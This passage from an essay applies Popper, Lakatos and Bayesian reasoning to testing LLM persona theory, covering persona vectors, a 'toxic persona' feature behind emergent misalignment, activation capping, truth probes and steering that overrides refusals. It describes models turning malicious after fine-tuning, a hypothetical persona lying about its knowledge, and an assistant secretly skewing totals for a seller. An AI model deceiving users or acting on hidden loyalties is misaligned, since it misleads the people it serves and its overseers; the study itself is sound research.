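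When a prediction about agreeableness fails, the sycophancy vector does not show which persona was active. If a model holds its position on a moral dilemma, a low sycophancy reading only confirms that it was not being sycophantic, which the tester already knew. An agreeable persona with firm moral views would produce the same reading as the default Assistant. To detect a switch, the tester needs to measure something other than the disputed trait. Beckmann and Butlin also note that the vectors tend to shift together during fine-tuning, so a change in one does not show that only that trait changed.

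Wang and colleagues searched for the cause of a change in GPT-4o's behaviour after it was fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that were more active after fine-tuning than before. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

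The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their sample. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found comparable features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%. Fine-tuning on bad data also weakened features related to the model's identity as an assistant, which fits the idea that one persona strengthens as the other weakens.

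### How deep an assigned role goes

When a prompt tells a model to be Charles Darwin, it isn't obvious whether a Darwin persona has replaced the Assistant or the Assistant is playing Darwin. This affects what one should predict. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that an Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort persona does not.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and calculated how strongly each model favoured each task. They then used only the default Assistant's choices to train a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts these preferences from the model's activations.

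In a test of the probe on Gemma, an evil persona's preferences correlated −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's preferences, but they correlated +0.243. In a separate test with 500 matched pairs, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under the Assistant and 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. A comparison probe given only the text of the conversation did not show this reversal, so the words of the prompt are unlikely to explain the result.

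The probe therefore appears to measure what the active persona favours, so reading a high score as a fact about "the model" is risky. The same score can mean approval of a poem or of a phishing email. The reversal could help a tester detect a switch of persona if they average over many tasks, since a correlation of 0.243 is too weak to be informative about any single one. A shifted score alone does not prove a switch, because telling a model "you adore cheese" also raised its scores for tasks about cheese while it was still the Assistant.

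In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked the same question about beliefs. They induced 15 historical characters in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B and collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's supposed belief that an ether transmits light. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements and scaled it so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also tested whether a model maintained a false claim after being asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and whether it reasoned from the claim when answering a later question.

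| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model to describe itself in character | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it concerns different falsehoods. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the two percentages cover all 13 categories of statement in that test. But the first two rows involve the same characters, and the difference between them is large.

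The lightly trained characters gave the right name, birthplace and occupation 98% of the time, and a detailed prompt alone achieved 100%. But they stood by 64.9% of the claims accepted in the character's day that are still considered true, and only 14.2% of those that have since turned out to be false. The real Darwin could not have told the two groups apart, so the model's modern knowledge was evidently still affecting what its Darwin character would defend.

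A forecast that "Darwin will defend the ether" would therefore usually fail. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model often withdrew the claim about the ether while still speaking as Darwin, so a tester who concluded that the Assistant had taken over would often be wrong. In those cases the role was active but controlled less of the behaviour than the forecast assumed. The same could be true of an agreeable character whose prompt changes little beyond how the character describes itself.

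### The rule against circular identification

It is tempting to reason that the Assistant would never have said such a thing, so the Assistant cannot have been active. The argument has a valid form:

If the Assistant is active, O occurs
O does not occur
Therefore the Assistant is not active

But the first line is the prediction under test. Anyone who uses it to prove that the persona switched has assumed that the description of the Assistant is correct, and can make the same assumption every time a prediction fails. The behaviour that contradicted the prediction therefore cannot be the only evidence of a switch.

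An internal measure can provide independent evidence if researchers have validated it on other data. Lu and colleagues' two-turn experiment is a good model because the reading came from a harmless reply, before any harm occurred. For a new case, the tester should use conversations in which the trait was not at issue to decide in advance which readings count as the Assistant's. The reading should also come from the model's own replies, because Beckmann and Butlin found that while Qwen was processing the user's messages, its position on the axis hardly depended on which persona had been answering.

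Wang and colleagues selected the toxic persona feature partly because steering with it caused misalignment, so its presence in those same models is weak evidence of a separate cause. Their experiments with mixtures of good and bad training data provide better evidence. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The models began to misbehave when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity was therefore not just another measure of the bad behaviour. But because this activity can increase when nothing goes wrong, an increase does not establish that the feature caused any particular failure.

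The model's other behaviour is a second source of evidence, if the rival persona predicts something besides the original failure. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and also stated that the United States has 38 states. The hypothesis that its character lived in the nineteenth century predicts this error, while the hypothesis that it had learned some odd vocabulary does not. The hypothesis that an unhelpful persona was active predicts only more unhelpfulness, so it explains very little.

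A tester can build this check into the agreeableness experiment. The prompt could give the agreeable character a home town, a profession and a strong dislike of boats, and the tester could ask about them after each dilemma. If the model loses these details when it refuses to yield, it has plausibly switched to another persona. If it keeps them, the agreeable character was probably still present in some form and did not yield. The Darwin results show why keeping the details is not conclusive evidence, because a model can keep up a character's biography while the character's supposed beliefs have little influence on what the model does.

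The most direct evidence comes from restoring the first persona and finding that the original prediction now succeeds. Lu and colleagues developed a technique for this called activation capping, which keeps the reading on the Assistant Axis from falling below a floor τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With a v of length 1, a floor of 5 and a current reading of 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is already above 5, nothing changes. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model recognised the signs of a crisis and suggested that the user seek contact with other people. Across 1,100 prompts that used personas to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

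This is good evidence that the position on the axis affects behaviour, but the floor was close to the average reading for the ordinary Assistant. Capping therefore also alters many replies that have not drifted, and it might improve behaviour by making the model more Assistant-like than usual. The tester can check for this by applying the same cap to conversations in which the persona was stable. If the behaviour changes there too, then the fact that the prediction succeeds under capping does not show that drift caused the failure.

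Retraining can also restore a persona, although it may leave other changes in place. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code. The health advice had reversed the broad change of character without fully removing the narrow coding habit, so a forecaster would have been right to expect ordinary conversation from the restored Assistant but wrong to expect safe code.

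Restarting the conversation is the easiest method but the least informative. It removes the drifted persona along with everything else in the history, so it does not distinguish a persona switch from any other effect of the context.

### Alice and Bob

Marks and colleagues give an example in which two personas produce the same answer. A pre-trained model can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to enact a version of Alice who knows the results and lies. Or it could enact Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the 2024 Olympics come up, in which case Bob is honestly saying that he doesn't know.

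Suppose someone predicted that Alice would answer honestly, but the user was misled. The description of Alice was wrong if she lied, but if Bob answered, she may still be honest, and the prediction failed because it was about the wrong character. Marks and colleagues use the example to illustrate what they call the router view, in which post-training may create a simple mechanism that selects personas and produces an effect, here deception, that none of them intends. Predicting the behaviour of the whole system would then require describing the selection mechanism as well as Alice.

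The denial itself cannot settle the matter, but the two explanations differ in what else they predict:

| Test | Alice is lying | Bob is answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 2024 Olympics and the 2022 football World Cup in one message | She knows the World Cup result | He knows neither |
| Ask where the next Summer Olympics will take place | Los Angeles | Tokyo |
| Compare the activations with those of Alice and Bob on unrelated questions | They resemble Alice's | They resemble Bob's |
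| Steer the model towards Alice | She still denies knowing | The correct answer appears |
| Steer the model towards honesty | The correct answer appears | He still doesn't know |

The World Cup question has to be in the same message. If the tester sends it separately, the model may have switched back to Alice, and a correct answer would fit both explanations. Even in one message, the model might switch halfway through its reply. If Alice is a skilful liar, she could also fail the first two tests on purpose to imitate someone whose knowledge ends in 2020. A reply that names the World Cup winner or mentions Los Angeles is therefore stronger evidence than one that appears ignorant.

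A truth probe can test whether the model represents the correct Olympic result as true while denying that it knows, but a high score may not show whether Alice is lying or Bob is answering. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts and light fine-tuning did not lower the truth scores of modern facts that a historical character would have rejected. If Bob is a shallow role of that kind, the probe will score the result as true in either case. A low score would favour Bob, provided that the probe still scored ordinary facts from before 2020 as true in the same conversation. Such a result is possible in principle, because Open Character Training did lower the scores of modern truths in the larger model.

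### What the internal measures can miss

A vector named after a trait may partly track a style of writing. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, its replies sounded like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Steering with one of these increased factual errors, whereas the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. "Toxic persona" is a reasonable label for what the feature does in many contexts, but a high reading does not imply that a model has every trait of a villain.

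Style can also affect readings on the Assistant Axis. Strong steering away from the Assistant often gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical voice. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic text, were among the messages that lowered the reading. A low reading may therefore mean only that the Assistant is writing in someone else's style. One check is to ask the same Assistant for a harmless passage in the style of the suspicious reply. If the reading for that passage falls just as far, the style is enough to explain the original low reading.

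Steering can also have side effects. Wang and colleagues had to limit its strength to keep incoherent replies at or below 10%. Gilg and colleagues found that steering along their preference direction could override refusals of harmful requests, and that its effect depended on the active persona. The same steering made the evil persona more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. If a predicted behaviour returns after steering, the tester should repeat the experiment with a random direction of equal strength. When Gilg and colleagues tested choices between tasks, a random direction had no effect.

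Fine-tuning can also make an existing probe unreliable by changing the direction it relies on. In Llama, the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, where 1 would mean they were identical. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They acknowledge that even a well-trained truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, a particular worry for Darwin's ether, which is false but sounds plausible.

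Most of these methods require access to activations, which developers of closed models do not normally give to outsiders. Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI. Lu and colleagues used three open models that had no reasoning training, and they say none was a frontier model, so the Assistant could be much more or less stable in the most capable systems of late 2026.

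Outsiders can still look for further behaviour expected from the rival persona, and they can try to restore the Assistant through conversation. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen had taken on the role of an information broker and was freely giving unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activation reading returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Someone who saw only the refusals could have inferred that the Assistant had returned, but the ordinary requests might also have changed the replies in some other way.

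## Judging whether an excuse for the failure is legitimate

Someone who keeps the persona posit after a failed prediction has to blame another premise. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet for the odd orbits of both Uranus and Mercury, but they found one only in the case of Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet disturbing Uranus must be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

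In 1859, Le Verrier tried the same strategy on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was advancing by 38 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicted, so he proposed one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, including during solar eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

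Both excuses were reasonable when Le Verrier proposed them, because each gave other astronomers a place to look. Vulcan was a good hypothesis that turned out to be false. It would have become a bad one if its defenders had added that no instrument could ever detect it.

### A test for excuses

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), accepted a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the whole theory easier to refute. The assumption that Neptune exists meets this condition, because Newton's theory implies a point of light in a certain place if there are eight planets but not if there are seven. A revision that only removes the conflict with the evidence is ad hoc.

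Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), judged a series of revisions as a whole. A series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that the previous one did not, and empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of those predictions. A series that isn't both is degenerating. To show why confirmation matters, Lakatos invented a physicist who sees a planet stray from its predicted path and proposes that an unseen neighbour is responsible. When no telescope finds the neighbour, the physicist says a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each excuse can be tested and each fails, but he never blames Newton's theory.

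The same test works for personas. Suppose T and A implied O, O did not occur, and someone explains the failure by replacing A with A′. This excuse is worth considering if T and A′ imply a new result N that T and A did not imply and that a researcher can check without relying on the original failure. It is credible only after someone has looked for N and found it.

A successful excuse supports the theory it rescues only if the theory was used to derive the new prediction. Le Verrier used Newton's laws to work out where Neptune was, so finding it there was evidence for those laws as well as for the planet. If A′ implies N without T, finding N only removes an objection to T.

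### The character who says that water boils at 50°C

Marks and colleagues discuss several cases of "complicating evidence", in which AI assistants behave in ways that no ordinary person or fictional character would. They suspect that in these cases the LLM is in some sense trying to simulate the Assistant but does it badly. To explain why this would not refute the persona selection model, they imagine a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. A reader could explain the mistake in three ways:

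1. The author knew the correct temperature and wanted the character to be wrong.
2. The author did not want the character to be wrong but could not write the character any better, perhaps because the author also believes that water boils at 50°C.
3. The words have some purpose other than portraying the character. For example, the author may be using the digits in the book to send readers a coded message.

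Marks and colleagues count only the coded message as evidence against their model, because in the other two cases the author is still doing their best to portray a character. This seems right, but a trait-based prediction can be wrong in those two cases as well. Suppose a reader predicted that the character, a chemist, would get basic facts right. If the author intended the mistake, the reader was wrong about the character. If the author was ignorant, the reader may have understood the character but wrongly assumed that the author could portray a competent chemist.

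The rest of the book might show which explanation is correct, even though the sentence about water doesn't. An ignorant author will have the narrator and every other chemist repeat the mistake, while an author who made it on purpose will probably have another character get the temperature right.

### What a capability limit predicts

A capability limit is like the author's ignorance. If it caused the failure, the same error should appear when the model plays other characters who would know the answer, and should disappear as the relevant ability improves. A model playing a character who wouldn't know the answer, such as a toddler, may get it wrong on purpose.

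Marks and colleagues apply this excuse to models that miscount the R's in "strawberry", because they think the underlying LLM probably lacks the correct count. An obvious possible cause is that a language model receives text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so its input does not directly show how a word is spelled. If this is the cause, the model should miscount as often when it plays a proofreader or a spelling champion as when it plays the Assistant, and it should do better in all three roles when the user puts spaces between the letters.

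The comparison also shows how much of the failure the excuse explains. Suppose someone predicted that a careful Assistant would count letters correctly 95% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. If the same model scores 70% both as a proofreader and when filling in a table without playing any character, inability explains 25 points of the 55-point shortfall, and the other 30 points need a different explanation.

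Improvement over time is weaker evidence, because developers can train a model to avoid an embarrassing mistake whatever caused it. A model can learn how many r's are in "strawberry" without getting any better at spelling. A tester should therefore use unfamiliar words and measure spelling ability with a separate task.

The claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 is a harder case. Marks and colleagues note that models make this mistake despite having advanced mathematical abilities, so the excuse has to be narrower than "the model is bad at maths", such as difficulty with decimals of different lengths. Schoolchildren make the same mistake, reasoning that 11 is more than 9. It looks inhuman only because the model can solve much harder problems.

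Another possible explanation is that the model is applying the convention for software versions, in which 9.11 normally comes after 9.9. In that case, the error should become rarer if the user says that the numbers are prices in dollars. If the model instead has difficulty with decimals of different lengths, the label should make little difference, but writing 9.90 instead of 9.9 should help. Writing 9.90 could also make the numbers look less like versions, so the price label is the more useful test.

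Marks and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses and do not report testing them with other characters or reworded questions. A comparison in *PersonaArena* (2026) is closer to the right design because it keeps the character fixed and changes the model. GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B both played Emma Butler at a family gathering where a former love interest brings up the past. GPT-5.1 moved the scene forward with a metaphor and a specific piece of unfinished business, while Qwen's Emma asked a generic question about herself. We would expect this difference if capability were the limit, but this is a single illustrative case, and the models also differ in training.

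*AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models simulate users with assigned profiles, suggests that ability is often not the problem. How well a model kept to its profile was largely independent of how well it did the tasks. One task was to choose apps for a new device while playing someone sceptical of social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated the device correctly but installed photo-sharing and public feed apps. GPT-6 Sol instead chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app that needed few permissions. Models playing a young pupil may also solve formal algebra, which *AgentPersonaBench* attributes to a failure to suppress what the model knows.

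A defender could reply that suppressing knowledge is itself an ability, which these models lack. That may be true, but almost any failure could be excused as a missing capability. To prevent this, the defender should name the ability and measure it in a task that does not involve the disputed character. For example, if a model playing a pupil can't suppress its knowledge of algebra, it should also struggle to write a realistic wrong answer for a teacher's worksheet.

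### Why "3 + 5 = 8" needs a different excuse

When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed in its reasoning that the equation is correct. In its reply, it then called the equation incorrect, called it correct, apologised for the confusion and ended by affirming it. An inability to add can't explain this, because the model had already worked out the right answer.

Marks and colleagues concede that people do not behave this way, since people on the internet rarely contradict themselves about simple facts. They attribute the contradiction to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the bias comes from conflicting beliefs the LLM has about the Assistant. It expects the Assistant to be knowledgeable, but also to say "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. Marks and colleagues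 compare the LLM to an actor who receives inconsistent stage directions and fails to produce a believable character.

If they are right, removing either pressure should make the reply consistent. But a simpler explanation predicts some of the same results. The model may have a habit of starting answers to such questions with "No", without any belief about what the Assistant would say. Meyer and colleagues found similar response biases in questionnaires.

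| Change to the question | Conflicting beliefs about the Assistant | A habit of starting with "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "What is 3 + 5?" | Consistent answer | Consistent answer |
| Ask whether 3 + 5 = 9 | Consistent "No" | Consistent "No" |
| Add that the question is not a trick | Fewer contradictions | Little change |
| Have the model play a teacher marking a child's sums | Fewer contradictions | Little change |

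The first two changes test whether there is a conflict. Only the last two test whether it comes from the LLM's picture of the character. Those two need a control, because any extra text might disrupt a habit. A tester could add an irrelevant remark of the same length and see whether the contradictions become rarer then too.

Marks and colleagues report none of these checks. They cite work by Arcuschin and others that documents similar reversals in several AI assistants, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to Haiku but doesn't explain it. If the last two changes did reduce the contradictions, that would support the persona selection model more than the letter-counting result could. Tokens would cause spelling mistakes whether or not models enact personas, but the trick-question explanation depends on the LLM having a picture of the Assistant.

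Marks and colleagues also apply the idea of a bad portrayal to meaningless strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. But a commenter on their post asks why such a string could not have changed the Assistant's personality instead.

### Whether "tried but failed" can absorb any result

The general excuse is that the LLM tried to enact the persona but failed. Without further detail, this excuse makes the persona selection model compatible with any observation, because whenever the Assistant doesn't act like a person, one can say that the LLM portrayed it badly. Marks and colleagues allow the Assistant to vary between contexts, and they state explicitly that their model does not claim that the simulation is perfect or that the LLM always stays in character. These qualifications are sensible, but each adds another way to explain a failed prediction, and the persona switches discussed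 above are one of these ways.

The best published version of the objection is a comment on their post that criticises the evidence for the model. The commenter argues that, for most of this evidence, the opposite result could have been explained just as plausibly. For example, if training on insecure code had not made language models malicious in other ways, a defender could have said that they correctly learned to enact a careless programmer, since most people who write insecure code mean no harm. The commenter concludes that "surprising forward predictions would be much more valuable than retrodictions".

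One of the three authors replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples included an unrequested command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. The author also argued that malice only has to become more likely than it was in the original model, not the most likely explanation.

A small calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose that the LLM initially gives a weight of 1% to a malicious Assistant, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write such code. After one example, the weight on malice is

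(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%

A malicious Assistant is now about nine times as likely as before, but still far less likely than a well-meaning one. The persona selection model therefore predicts an increase in malicious behaviour, and a decrease would have counted against it. It does not predict the size of the increase, so a defender could have dismissed a null result as an increase too small to detect. The author admitted that a null result would not have been strong evidence against the model, but insisted that counting it as support would have been absurd.

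The commenter's argument works better against another result that Marks and colleagues cite. A model trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the evil one of the first when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. A defender could say that the model had learned to enact the Terminator, whose behaviour depends on the film. If the model had stayed good, the defender could equally have said that it had learned to enact a good character. The commenter found the archaic bird names harder to explain away, since such names clearly suggest the nineteenth century more than the present.

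*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical response to the post, grants that persona theory explains many observations, including the effects of training on insecure code. But this does not answer the commenter's complaint that the theory could also have explained the opposite observations.

Marks and colleagues' model predicts human-like intentions, but the LLM's abilities limit how well it carries them out. They count behaviour far from that of any real or fictional character as evidence against the model, along with words that serve a purpose other than portraying the character. For example, suppose a shopping assistant's arithmetic mistakes always favoured one seller, whether that required a total to be too high or too low. Ignorance of arithmetic would not explain that pattern, but the Assistant's secret loyalty to the seller would. The tester would therefore still have to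 find out whether the purpose belonged to the character or to something outside any persona.

So the model does rule something out, but the answer works only if a tester can identify the intention without inferring it from the behaviour. This was partly possible in the "3 + 5 = 8" case, because the reasoning before the reply contained the correct sum. Without such evidence, "it meant to do what the character would do" is an assumption.

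The excuse for letter counting passes Popper's standard because it names a specific limit and makes predictions that could easily turn out false. It is also the most plausible of the excuses. The excuse for 9.11 passes only in its narrower form, as a specific problem with decimals. The conflicting-beliefs explanation of "3 + 5 = 8" is admissible, but a simple habit of saying "No" is a strong rival explanation. "Tried but failed" does not pass by itself. In Lakatos's terms, the persona selection model's response to these cases is theoretically progressive because it makes new predictions, but not yet empirically progressive because Marks and colleagues have not reported confirming any of them.

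### Capability as an excuse in trait tests

The same standard applies when a prediction about agreeableness or caution fails. Suppose a cautious character turns over too many cards in the Columbia Card Task. One possible excuse is that the model couldn't work out how the risk grows with each card, in which case its choices reveal little about the character's caution. The tester can check this by asking the model, with no character assigned, which of two choices is riskier. This excuse is legitimate if the model usually answers wrong, but not if it answers correctly and the cautious character still takes the riskier option.

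Lack of ability is a much less plausible excuse when the agreeable character does not give way to the user. Changing a yes to a no requires almost no ability, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models changed more than half of their answers when no questionnaire came first. Anyone who still blames a limit on ability would have to identify a more specific one, such as difficulty staying in an assigned character while reasoning about a dilemma. If that were the limit, the character should give way more often on easier questions, such as which of two restaurants to choose.

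## Dividing the blame with probabilities

Even after testing every suspect premise, a researcher will often still doubt several of them. For example, they might be fairly sure of the questionnaire and the wording of the dilemmas but unsure whether agreeable characters give way to strangers. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them with Bayes' rule, think these different levels of confidence are enough to divide the blame. A single failure can lower the probability of some premises much more than others.

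Jon Dorling worked out the standard version in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach popularised it. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, quotes their claim that Bayes' theorem answers the questions Lakatos left unanswered. Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any core theory progressively by blaming auxiliary assumptions, so his criterion doesn't measure how much one failure should damage the theory.

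### Why astronomers blamed the tides

Dorling's example concerns the Moon, which appears to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected prediction did not match the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. A slowing Earth makes the Moon seem to speed up, because astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock.

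Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the Earth's rotation a probability of 0.6. If the assumption was false, the observed acceleration was equally probable whether or not Newton was right. If the assumption was true, Newton's theory ruled the acceleration out, and only about 2% of the rival theories, weighted by plausibility, could account for it. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and the probability of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

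Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that a higher starting probability explains little of why Newton's theory survived. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07, so the assumption still takes nearly all of the blame. Abandoning Newton's theory would not have helped, because almost every rival theory had the same trouble with the Moon.

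Dorling thought it was usually unreasonable to protect a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption in the social sciences, where it is easy to find a plausible rival that predicts the result the theory failed to predict. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories predicted that they would rise, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory even if an auxiliary assumption could be blamed.

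### A trait claim with doubtful auxiliaries

The same calculation works for a trait-based prediction. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Let T be the claim that a model has an agreeable persona, and A the claim that every auxiliary assumption holds. Suppose T has a probability of 0.70 and A a probability of 0.40, roughly what four independent auxiliaries at 0.8 each would give. Suppose for now that T and A are also independent.

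The prediction is that the model will usually give way to the user. If T and A are both true, the prediction still has a 0.05 chance of failing. If either is false, the model might still give way for some other reason, so the chance of failure is 0.50.

There are four combinations of T and A. The calculation multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance of failure under it, then divides each product by their total:

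| Combination | Before | Chance of failure | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| T true, A false | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.56 |
| T false, A true | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.16 |
| Both false | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.374 | 1.00 |

Adding the two rows in which T is true gives T a new probability of 0.60, and adding the two in which A is true gives A a new probability of 0.20. The failure has halved the probability of the auxiliaries but reduced that of the trait claim by only a seventh.

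Now suppose that the researcher had checked the auxiliaries first. If a sound auxiliary passes its check 95% of the time and a faulty one passes 10% of the time, passing raises an auxiliary from 0.8 to about 0.97. Four passes raise A from about 0.41 to 0.90. The same failure then has a very different effect:

| Combination | Before | Chance of failure | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 | 0.15 |
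| T true, A false | 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.0350 | 0.16 |
| T false, A true | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.1350 | 0.62 |
| Both false | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2165 | 1.00 |

T falls to 0.31, while A falls only to 0.77. The behavioural test is unchanged, so the failure is stronger evidence against T only because of the earlier checks. If the model had given way as predicted, T would also have risen further with the checks, to 0.81 instead of 0.76.

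A short formula gives the same results. The odds of T are P(T) divided by P(not T), and Bayes' rule says that

new odds of T = old odds of T × P(failure | T) / P(failure | not T)

If T is true, the chance of failure is 0.05 × P(A) + 0.50 × (1 − P(A)), or 0.50 − 0.45 × P(A). If T is false, it is 0.50. Dividing one by the other gives

new odds of T = old odds of T × (1 − 0.9 × P(A))

The failure multiplies the odds of T by 0.64 if the probability of A is 0.40, and by 0.19 if it is 0.90. If A had no chance of being true, the failure would not change the odds of T.

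### What a model without the trait would do

The example assumes that a model without an agreeable persona would fail the prediction half the time. Dorling's analysis of the Moon suggests that this number could matter a great deal. With A back at 0.40, here is what happens if only this number changes:

| Chance of failure if T is false and A is true | T after the failure | A after the failure |
|---|---|---|
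| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

A value of 0.05 would be reasonable if training had made almost every chat model eager to please, so that even a disagreeable one would usually give way. The failed prediction would then not make T less probable, because the alternatives to T led to the same false prediction. A value of 0.95 would be reasonable if only an agreeable model would usually give way.

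The right value therefore depends on how the researcher words the prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models changed 55% of their answers when no questionnaire came first, so a value near 0.50 seems fair if the prediction is that a model will usually give way. A value of 0.95 is more realistic if the prediction is that an agreeable prompt will make the model give way more often than it does by default, because a prompt that changes only how the model describes itself should produce no increase. With well-checked auxiliaries at 0.90, the failure would then reduce the probability of T to 0.20. Comparing a model with its own default is therefore a harder test of the trait claim than measuring how often it gives way.

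### When the auxiliaries depend on the trait

Some auxiliary assumptions depend on T, so T and A are not always independent, as we have assumed so far. If the model has no agreeable persona, a questionnaire cannot measure that persona's agreeableness, and the persona cannot have been active during the test. If A includes the assumption that the questionnaire measured this trait or that the persona was active, A can be true only when T is true.

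Suppose that A still has a probability of 0.40 if T is true, but has no chance of being true if T is false. The overall probability of A is then 0.70 × 0.40, or 0.28, and only three combinations remain:

| Combination | Before | Chance of failure | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| T true, A false | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.56 |
| Both false | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.40 |
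| Total | 1.00 | | 0.374 | 1.00 |

T falls to 0.60 again, while A falls from 0.28 to 0.04. The result for T is the same because it depends on P(A | T), the probability that the auxiliaries hold if the trait claim is true. If the 0.40 had instead been the overall probability of A, P(A | T) would have been 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57, and T would have fallen to 0.53. Researchers who estimate their confidence in the auxiliaries should therefore specify which of the two probabilities they mean.

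Dependence also rules out some combinations of probabilities. If A implies T, nobody can coherently give A a probability of 0.90 and T a probability of 0.70. The checks can instead raise P(A | T) to 0.90. The failure then lowers T to 0.31, as before, but it also lowers A from 0.63 to 0.15. Much of that drop reflects the new doubt about whether there was anything for the questionnaire to measure, rather than a separate fault in the questionnaire.

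Dorling thought scientists could usually restore independence by stating the auxiliary more narrowly. A researcher could assume that the model's answers are free of response bias and consistent from one session to the next, instead of assuming that "the questionnaire measures the model's agreeableness". Either narrower assumption can be true whether or not the model has an agreeable persona, and the researcher can check both without first deciding whether it has one.

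### Why ten failures can count for little more than one

Suppose that the prediction fails again. If the second test uses the same questionnaire, task and setting, both tests depend on the same A. If it replaces all of them, it depends on a new set of auxiliaries, which might be sound even if the old ones were not. The table shows the probability of T after repeated failures, starting from 0.70, with each set of auxiliaries at 0.40 and independent of T:

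| Number of failures | Same auxiliaries every time | New auxiliaries every time |
|---|---|---|
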